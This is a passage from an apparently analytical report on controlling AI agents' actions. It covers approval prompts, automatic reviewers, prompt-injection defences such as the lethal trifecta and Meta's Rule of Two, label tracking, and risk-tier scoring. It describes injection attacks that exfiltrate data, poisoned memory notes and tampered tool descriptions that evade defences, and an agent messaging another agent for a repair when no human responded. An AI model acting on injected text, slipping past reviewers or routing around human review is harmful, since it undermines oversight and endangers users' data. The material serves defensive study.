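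Claude Code's classifier also has to decide what counts as permission. If a user writes "you can force-push", meaning the agent may overwrite a project's shared history, the action stays blocked because Anthropic requires the message to name the branch as well. An approval that does so covers one such action unless the user makes it a standing one. Restrictions are easier to state, since "don't push" is enough. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so a restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, whereas a written deny rule stays in effect.

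Allowing an agent to send a message can amount to allowing whatever the message causes. Clinton describes an incident-response agent that could read logs, post in the company's Slack channels and draft documents. In November 2025 his team gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, it found the cause of a fault, detected that no person had arrived, and sent another agent a Slack message requesting a repair. The first agent had not exceeded its permissions. The repair waited for a person only because the company required human review of code changes. Claude Code now runs messages between agents through the classifier before delivering them.

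### How carefully people read approval prompts

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Measuring attention requires slipping in a request that the reviewer ought to refuse.

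Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed. Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

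The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, low stakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer would have stopped useful work.

Anthropic also compared Manual mode and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model scored the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of Manual mode sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used Manual mode for riskier work.

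Many users avoid approval prompts. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. For 5% of users the rule allows every command, and for another 43% it allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode because they would let the riskiest commands run without being checked by the classifier.

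Users also rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used its products, across millions of interactions according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing steadily, but notes that Claude Code then asked about each action by default, so part of the increase may come from users eventually changing a setting they had never liked.

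### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

An automatic reviewer can block a harmless action (a false positive) or allow a harmful one (a false negative). Claude Code's classifier uses two stages to balance these errors. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding.

Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process flagged only 0.4%. But the full process also let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 1.8% for the quick check alone. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the full process missed about nine, or 17%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly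 be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Better detection of dangerous commands would not fix this, because the mistake is about what the user meant.

OpenAI's reviewer judges only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. On artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's instructions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection, but human and automated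 testers still found ways to mislead it.

Trajectory Labs compared the two products in a test that Anthropic commissioned, running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review. This difference reflects the models more than the reviewers, because the average attack success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09% even in bypass mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review lowered the rate considerably, from 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

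### An invented example of base rates

The value of an alert depends on how common harmful actions are and on the reviewer's error rates. In an invented example, a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 1,000 are harmful. An automatic check catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
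| Harmless calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All calls | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The check raises 10,940 alerts, of which about 9% are real. Reviewing them all at thirty seconds each would take a person about 91 hours, and approving the action would be correct more than nine times out of ten.

Suppose the reviewers do no better than Anthropic's testers and refuse 13.6% of the harmful calls they see. They would stop about 129 of the 950 and approve the other 821. Software that blocked every flagged call would stop all 950, so letting a person override it makes the company less safe. Companies use reviewers because the software would also block 9,990 harmless calls. Real reviewers might do better than the testers because they would know that each call had already been flagged.

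If the check wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless calls, as Anthropic's full process did, about 19% of the alerts would be real. Checking fewer calls can raise that share even more. Suppose only 72,000 of the million calls leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and all 1,000 harmful calls are among them. Checking only those 72,000 calls, with the original error rates, would raise 1,660 alerts, and 57% would be real. This is a statistical reason to base approval on whether a call leaves the sandbox, but it weakens with every harmful call that stays inside, such as the deletion of the old notes.

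If a blocked agent is told the reason and tries something else, a false alarm leads to one retry instead of taking up a person's time. Both companies do this, and people mainly see the cases where the agent fails to find another route. Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough, since Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers also need to understand what a request would do. This may partly explain why users reject plans so much more often than commands, although they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

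### Limits on risk that builds up

A series of permitted calls can do harm even when each call looks acceptable. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log entry with hidden instructions and keeps restarting a service. The agent has permission to restart it, but the repeated restarts keep it unavailable. The paper's system, developed at Perplexity and two American universities, keeps running totals and intervenes when one passes a limit.

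Before a task starts, a language model turns the user's request into explicit constraints, such as the permitted recipient of an email or the maximum amount of a transfer. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of expected tools and limits on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so roughly one harmless run in twenty would exceed it. A fixed program that contains no AI model then checks every call.

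If a call breaks an explicit constraint or uses an unexpected tool, RATION blocks it. If the call exceeds one of the limits on totals, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that limit by half. A limit of eight data-changing calls would become twelve, then eighteen, then twenty-seven. This lets a long, legitimate task continue without constant interruption, but an agent under an attacker's influence also gets a higher limit each time it continues despite the prompt.

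Du and colleagues tested RATION and thirteen other defences on four benchmarks, in which agents carry out simulated tasks and attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. They divided the tasks into five groups and set the limits for each group using the other four, so that no limits were tested on the tasks used to set them.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
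|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Some defences stopped more attacks on DTap and AgentDyn but also prevented much more useful work. One defence, which restricts the available tools, cut the rate of successful attacks on DTap to 11.2% but also cut the rate of completed tasks under attack to 27.3%. The tests used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks, partly because attacks still worked on these models often enough to measure a defence. A defence would help less with a model that already resists nearly every attack.

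Most of the protection came from rules based on the user's own request. On AgentDyn, constraints on single actions cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals that the user stated or implied, such as a maximum number of emails, cut it to 9.1%. The list of expected tools lowered it to 5.9%, and the limits learned from past runs lowered it to 1.4%. The learned limits also reduced the rate of completed tasks under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom part of DTap, they stopped no additional attacks.

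Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better. In the telecom tests, their two automated methods succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of attempts, mainly by tampering with tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored trusted descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

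## Limits on combinations of access

Some triggers fire only when a system has a particular combination of access. An email assistant may read mail, open files and send messages every day, and banning any of these would make it much less useful. But together they are dangerous, because a stranger's prompt injection could take over the assistant and make it email out the payroll file. A running total can show that an agent has sent too many emails, but it would not reveal this leak, which takes only one.

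### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", named the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish whose instructions to follow. An attacker could therefore email instructions to an assistant that can read a payroll file and send mail, and the assistant might send the file to the attacker. This particular theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

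External communication is easy to overlook. Willison's definition covers sending mail, but also any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link, because a web address can carry stolen text to the attacker's server. One tool can supply the whole combination. He describes a GitHub connection that could read private code, read public issues filed by an attacker, and expose the code in a pull request.

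A trigger based on the combination can fire after a seemingly trivial change. If a company's assistant already reads the whole inbox, adding a tool that fetches weather reports from any web address completes the trifecta. A reviewer who saw only the weather tool would probably approve it. Willison thinks the Model Context Protocol makes this more likely because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor can protect them from the result.

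Limiting access is attractive because defences against prompt injection remain unreliable. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers got past all twelve published defences they attacked.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who gets an agent to delete a database doesn't need anything to leave the company. In October 2025 Meta published a broader rule, inspired partly by Willison's post, which asks whether an agent has these properties:

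- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three without starting a new session must not operate autonomously, and at a minimum it needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the limit to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, but it doesn't say what evidence would show that this has happened.

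Three properties give eight combinations. The table shows an email assistant in each of them.

| Properties | What the assistant does | Under Meta's rule | If A and C may not be combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corrects the spelling of a public notice the employee pastes in | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| A | Summarises a stranger's message that contains nothing private | Runs alone | Runs alone |
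| B | Answers questions about the employee's own notes | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| C | Sends a public notice the employee wrote | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| A and B | Reads the whole inbox and shows her a summary | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| A and C | Answers strangers from an account that holds nothing private | Runs alone | Needs supervision |
| B and C | Reads only mail from trusted colleagues and replies to it | Runs alone | Runs alone |
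| A, B and C | Reads the whole inbox and sends replies | Needs supervision | Needs supervision |

The rule lets agents run unsupervised with seven of the eight combinations of access. Meta cautions that following the rule is not enough to protect against other problems, such as an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

The last column comes from an objection by Willison. He welcomed the rule because it covers state changes, which his trifecta left out. But Meta's diagram marked the overlap between A and C as "safe", and he pointed out that an agent that takes in untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. The assistant in that row could send thousands of fraudulent messages in the company's name. Excluding the pair leaves six combinations that can run unsupervised. Willison conceded that an exception makes the "Rule of Two" less simple.

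The exception also makes B irrelevant, because the two rows that need supervision are the ones that contain both A and C, whether or not the agent can reach anything private. The rule becomes a ban on combining untrusted input with the power to act. Applying the ban doesn't require deciding what counts as sensitive, but it would cover one of Meta's own examples, a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses from a browser with no saved logins.

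A narrower exception would split C into state changes and external communication, since Willison's complaint was about state changes. An agent would need supervision if it combined untrusted input with the ability to change state, or if it had the original trifecta of untrusted input, private data and external communication. It could still search the web unsupervised if it had no access to private data and could not change state.

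Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, including systems that hold no private data. He explained that an agent without B can freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

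This reply preserves the rule by reading B more broadly. If the company's public mail account matters to its security, because anyone who controls it can write to customers in the company's name, then the assistant in the disputed row has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's own version of an email agent with only A and C runs in a test environment. The count of seven still holds, but hardly any working email assistant would belong in that row. Someone also has to judge whether an account matters to security, which is less clear than whether an agent can open private files.

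A property can also count as absent when a developer has only restricted it. Meta's sample agent, Email-Bot, still sends mail in its A and B version, but only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Its B and C version still reads mail, but only from trustworthy senders such as close friends. An auditor who looked only at the list of functions would find all three properties in both versions. To apply the rule as Meta does, the auditor would also have to test the restrictions, including what happens when someone takes over a close friend's account.

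### Sessions, memory and the inbox

The limit applies per session, so its effect depends on when a new session starts. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. The context window is the text the model uses to produce its next output, so clearing it removes any hidden instructions it contains.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. An agent could browse the internet with A and C, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta calls this a one-way switch. It has to be one-way because the web text stays in the context window. If the agent regained its connection after reading the internal files, an instruction in that text could make it send them out.

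A fresh context window doesn't isolate an agent from earlier sessions if it can read notes saved during them. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads a stranger's email in a session that can't send messages, and saves a note that all invoices should be copied to a certain address. On Tuesday it starts a new session, reads the note, handles mail from colleagues and sends replies. Neither session appears to have all three properties, yet Tuesday's session contains the stranger's instruction and can act on it. Private data can carry over the same way if Monday's note contains salaries and Tuesday's session can write to strangers.

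Meta's post does not discuss stored memory. The sensible reading is that a note based on untrusted text is an untrustworthy input, which would give Tuesday's session all three properties. But the software can apply this reading only if it has recorded where the note came from. Otherwise, an organisation would have to treat every saved note as untrusted or erase the agent's memory between sessions.

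An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content. Willison calls email "a perfect source of untrusted content" because an attacker can write to the assistant, and the same inbox may hold password resets and contracts. In Meta's attack scenario, spam supplies the untrusted content (A) and the user's inbox supplies the private data (B). The security practitioner who annotated Meta's post calls this the big problem, since someone has to separate the spam from the private mail. He also doubts Meta's suggestion to filter material by author for coding agents, because most code changes are unsigned.

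An assistant that reads a whole inbox has both A and B from the start, so whether the combination rule applies depends only on C, the ability to send messages or change anything. Read literally, the rule would even apply to an assistant that saves a draft or marks a message as read. Meta presumably did not intend this, because Email-Bot may prepare drafts for a person to check, but the rule's wording doesn't exclude it.

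### Tracking where data came from

Under the Rule of Two, an assistant that can read strangers' mail has property A even on a day when only colleagues write. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, bases the trigger on use rather than access by tracking what has actually entered the session. Software labels each piece of data as it arrives and copies those labels to anything derived from it.

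Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read something. If text z draws on documents x and y, its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

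For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a price list, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a memo, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. It allows a consequential action, such as deleting a file, if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. It allows a call that sends data out if the context is trusted or if every recipient may already read the data. The program blocks anything else or asks a person to approve it. If the company labels colleagues' mail as trusted, the assistant could read a colleague's note and then write to a client without approval. If it had read a stranger's email first, the same message would need approval unless the client was already allowed to read its contents.

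This policy is aimed at attackers and does little to prevent careless disclosure. If no untrusted content has entered the session, the policy would allow the assistant to put the name of a secret takeover target into a search query.

Labels also help with the inbox, because each message, or part of a message, has its own label. Someone still has to decide which parts a stranger can control. In an example run from the study, the software hides email bodies from the agent but leaves the senders' addresses visible, even though senders choose those too.

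Once the model reads one untrusted email, the untrusted label spreads to everything it does afterwards in that context. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, reduces this problem by replacing untrusted text with a placeholder. The main model can pass the placeholder to a tool, or query a second, isolated model about the hidden text, without seeing the text. If the main model needs to read the text, it can open the placeholder, but the context then becomes untrusted.

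Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It shows the agent which labels and policies apply, so that the agent can plan around them, and requires the agent to justify opening a placeholder. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, a single endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, the endorsement covers that instruction too.

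The researchers compared four designs on AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call. Another adds labels without hiding any text, and the remaining two are FIDES and PRUDENTIA. The researchers ran each test five times without attacks and counted the calls that would have needed a person, assuming that the person would approve them. These are the average results with GPT-5:

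| Design | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic agent with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Tracking labels alone removed about a fifth of the approvals without changing how many tasks the agent completed. PRUDENTIA removed most of the rest. Its results were less favourable with GPT-4o, a weaker model. It completed 61.4% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent, and needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES. The FIDES figure is lower partly because FIDES completed only 56.3% of tasks and the count excludes failed tasks. PRUDENTIA's gains seem to depend on a model that can plan well around the restrictions.

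The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser. Its 84 test cases each pair a harmless task, either posting a comment or upvoting a post, with a prompt injection on a simulated GitLab or Reddit site. Across four models, the attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. WASP is an easy test for the method because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

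PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost about four to ten times as much as with the basic labelled agent, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce costs.

The security guarantee assumes that the labels and policies are correct and that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it does not cover malicious tool descriptions or the model's own errors. It also assumes that a person would stop any harmful call sent for approval, which is optimistic given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused.

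Untrusted text can reach the user even when the policy works as intended. In the example run, the agent opens an email without endorsement and shows the user a password-reset link from it. No consequential call follows, so no one has to approve anything. If an attacker had written the email, the link would have reached the user the same way, and she might have clicked it.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

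Tracking labels requires a developer to rebuild the agent. A simpler approach is to restrict only outbound communication and leave access to private data and untrusted content unchanged. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting of this kind in February. OpenAI designed it for a small group of people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams, and offered it first on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts.

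ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is meant to stop hidden instructions from sending data out. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It can't download files or use Agent Mode or Deep Research, which carries out long searches. The mode also limits images, which makes sense because fetching an image sends a request to whoever hosts it. These restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack. *Lockdown Mode*, an OpenAI help page, acknowledges that hidden instructions can still enter through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort an answer.

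The restriction does not change ChatGPT's memory or affect network access in Codex. On workplace accounts that an administrator manages, it does not automatically disable connected apps either, so the administrator has to decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against allowing any action by an untrusted app. For trusted apps, it considers reading less risky than writing, and advises administrators to enable a write action only when they are confident that no malicious outsider could see its effects. That might allow a note in a private project, but not a comment on a public page. OpenAI says leaks remain possible through enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" or new techniques.

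People turn on Lockdown Mode when they judge that a user or a task needs more protection. On a personal account, the user can turn it off for a single chat from a menu. But if an administrator has assigned an employee a Lockdown Mode role, the restriction stays until a workspace owner removes her from that role, even if she is given another role with wider permissions.

The "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI introduced at the same time, is a milder measure. It marks a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, particularly those that involve network access. For example, a developer who opens Codex's internet access setting sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what the risks are and when such access is appropriate. The developer can still turn the feature on.

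OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once it decides that security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use, but it gives no criteria for that decision. The label also applies to one feature at a time, so a developer working on a public recipe site gets the same warning about internet access as one whose project contains customer records, although only the second has private data to lose.

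## Scores and tiers assigned before an agent is used

An organisation can assess a whole system before anyone uses it, considering its tools, data, audience and supervision together, and then place it in a tier. This accounts for what else the system can reach, which a warning label on one feature does not. Some organisations assign tiers using written descriptions, and others calculate a score.

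### Stanford's three levels

Stanford's risk levels still center on data sensitivity, but they now also depend on a system's actions, tool access, influence on decisions, autonomy and exposure to outsiders.

| Level | What can put a system there | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal information only, Low Risk data, read-only actions, no outside exposure | A deployment checklist and continuing reassessment by the owner |
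| Moderate | Analysing internal business data, informing internal decisions, or limited tool use within a defined workflow | Also monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to escalate problems to a person |
| High | Tool calls affecting sensitive data, unsupervised work across core record systems, or actions that are hard to reverse | Also human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch |

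Stanford introduces each list of criteria with "any of the following", so one system can fit two levels. A budget assistant that looks up administrative data in a fixed workflow fits Moderate. It also fits High if a lookup counts as a tool call "affecting" that data, but not if "affecting" means altering. Stanford gives no rule for choosing between levels, though a cautious owner would choose the higher one.

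Stanford also classifies every system's deployment as individual, internal workflow or external-facing. External-facing agents must disclose that they are AI, and they need output filters, continuous monitoring and a named person on call for incidents. The email assistant from earlier sections is hard to place because it works under one employee's login, like an individual agent, but outsiders receive its output once it sends replies.

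Stanford says every deployment starts with a self-service checklist, and only high-risk and third-party systems must also go through a data risk assessment. It chose this arrangement to avoid a bottleneck. The initial classification matters because an owner who classifies an approved system as Moderate instead of High may avoid the assessment.

At any level, Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* recommends blocking tools that send email, post on the web, change calendars or handle money, unless the agent needs them and someone has approved them.

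### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is guidance for organisations and has no official tiers, unlike the EU's AI Act, which has risk classes. The government notice *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the first version in January. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

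IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the range of actions it can take, and how reversible they are. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to external systems, and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent. External access affects both because an outside connection can leak data or overload someone else's system, and can also bring in a prompt injection.

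In one of IMDA's case studies, the data infrastructure company Stability Solutions added controls when it created its first public-facing agent. Its 26 internal agents share information widely, but it gave the public-facing agent a separate, curated set of data and had employees vet messages from outsiders before the agent saw them.

IMDA assigns no weights to its factors, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent. Companies that want tiers have to design their own. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent and scored each type of ticket on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the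 fault and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

Dayos therefore applies three tiers to one agent, so it does not restrict password resets just because the same agent also diagnoses failed connections between company systems. But the tier for a task depends on how someone sorts the tickets. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lightest tier and "permission modifications" in the strictest, although granting an access request usually means modifying somebody's permissions.

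MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, classifies each agent as a whole into one of five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those at the middle levels an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels an architecture review, with testing where appropriate. By default, MSD also restricts agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's platform, because the supplier may not have thoroughly tested actions that cross platforms.

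### How ARC scores an agent

In ARC, Liu and colleagues score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy
- decision scope
- temporal coupling, meaning how far its actions set off further actions
- action authority, from giving advice to executing transactions
- system reach
- blast radius, or how widely harm could spread
- persistence, or how long it remembers information
- reversibility, with a high score for actions that nobody can undo
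- control over other agents
- data sensitivity
- aggregation risk, meaning harm from combining pieces of information
- data egress, meaning the routes by which data can leave

An agent is Low risk if it scores 1 on every dimension and its average is below 1.5. It is Medium if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is High if any dimension scores 3, or if a separate assessment finds that it acts with full autonomy while a person can only monitor it.

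One worked example is a tool-using agent whose supervisor can step in. It scores 3 for system reach because it uses third-party services, and 3 for data egress because those services give data several ways out. It scores 1 for control over other agents and 2 on the other nine dimensions. The agent is rated High because either 3 is enough for that tier, even though its total of 25 and average of 2.08 look like Medium.

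Another example, a decision support system, is rated High although its scores average only 1.42, because such systems may use clinical or financial records. These records score 3 for data sensitivity, which the average obscures.

An agent in the Low tier needs documentation, basic oversight and audit logs. A Medium agent also needs measures such as limits on its behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. A High agent needs measures such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and possibly board approval.

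Liu and colleagues say they keep the average to separate Low from Medium, but under their wording it never affects that decision. An agent that scores 2 on any dimension is already at least Medium, so the only agents left have a 1 on every dimension and an average of 1. The rule therefore uses the highest score, with an extra condition for full autonomy.

Because the tier is based on the highest of twelve scores, an agent can be Low only if all twelve are 1, which is one of 531,441 possible combinations. None of the seven worked examples is Low. Even a code-completion tool that only offers suggestions is Medium, because it remembers the session and can see confidential code.

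### Averages, maximums and overrides

The table applies three rules to the published scores. The average rule uses ARC's boundary of 1.5 and an assumed second boundary of 2.5. The override rule starts with the same average but rates an agent High if it scores 3 for system reach or data egress.

| Agent | Total | Average | Tier by average | Tier by maximum | Tier by average with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
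| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | Medium | High | High |
| Physical agent, such as a driverless car | 23 | 1.92 | Medium | High | Medium |
| Decision support system | 17 | 1.42 | Low | High | Low |
| Payment agent | 15 | 1.25 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Code-completion tool | 14 | 1.17 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | Low | Medium | Low |

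With these boundaries, averaging puts nothing in the High tier, which requires at least 30 of the 36 possible points. A driverless car is rated Medium even though it scores 3 on autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility. Adding more questions on which the car scores 1 would lower its average further without making it safer.

Using the maximum score avoids this but discards most of the information. The decision support system, with one 3, ends up in the same tier as the driverless car, which has four 3s. The total is a poor way to choose the tier, but it might help a company decide which High agents to review first.

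An override lets an organisation decide which dangers are serious enough to justify the strictest controls on their own. The override in the table suits an organisation worried about leaks, but it leaves the driverless car in Medium because it doesn't cover irreversible physical harm. Adding an override for every such danger would eventually reproduce the maximum rule. A short list is still useful because the organisation has to state openly which dangers qualify, for example sending data to outsiders but not long-term memory.

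*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) multiplies two numbers to give an agent a score from 1 to 9. The first is 1 if the agent only reads data, 2 if it only writes and 3 if it does both. The second runs from 1 to 3 and rises with the agent's independence. A fully autonomous fraud detector that only reads transactions scores 3, while an agent that can only write and needs approval for every change scores 2. Yet Huang argues that the fraud detector is inherently less risky because it can't change anything, so his formula ranks the two agents in the opposite order from his own judgement. The formula also leaves out outside exposure, though he recommends considering the sensitivity of the data separately.

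### A weighted score for tools

Counting an agent's tools can be misleading, because a hundred tools that look up records may be less dangerous than one that wires money. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a score for financial institutions to use that weights each tool by what it can do and limits how much the tools can add in total.

They give internal read-only tools a weight of 0.5 and external read-only tools a weight of 1. A tool that makes reversible changes has a weight of 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes has a weight of 5. If an agent has a, b, c and d tools of these four kinds, its tool score is:

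T = min(0.5a + b + 2.5c + 5d, 20)

The overall risk score combines T with the harm a mistake could cause (I, from 1 to 10) and the agent's autonomy (A, from 1 to 5):

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in the strictest tier, and one that scores at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 is in the middle tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj call the strictest tier Tier 1, which is the name of the lightest tier in ARC.

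The cap of 20 matters for agents with many harmless tools. In one of their examples, an agent with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 searches company logs and documents with 60 internal read-only tools. Its tools score 30 in total, which the cap reduces to 20, so its risk score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well inside the lightest tier. Adding the uncapped tool total to I × A, without weights, would give 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades.

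In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring, an agent's tools add at most 8 points, but those points can move it into a higher tier. An agent with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 3 scores 7.2 before its tools are counted, and forty internal read-only tools would raise it to exactly 15.2, the start of the middle tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier", but their argument supports only the narrower claim that the tool points are too few to reach the middle tier by themselves.

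Without the tool term, seven of the 17 agents in their own example would drop to a lighter tier. The agent that reports on capital, for instance, would fall from 29.0 to 24.0 and leave the strictest tier. The tool term's influence is probably desirable in a score meant to account for wire transfers, but it is larger than the claim suggests.

The cap also has a drawback. If the log-searching agent gains a tool for wire transfers, its tool score stays at the cap of 20, and its risk score stays at 9.2 unless somebody also raises its impact. A separate cap for each kind of tool would solve this, because the 60 read-only tools could add only a limited amount and the first irreversible tool would still raise the score.

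The four kinds don't include outbound communication. Sending an email would presumably count as an irreversible change, with a weight of 5. A web search would count as an external read, with a weight of 1, whatever the query reveals.

### What the numbers rest on

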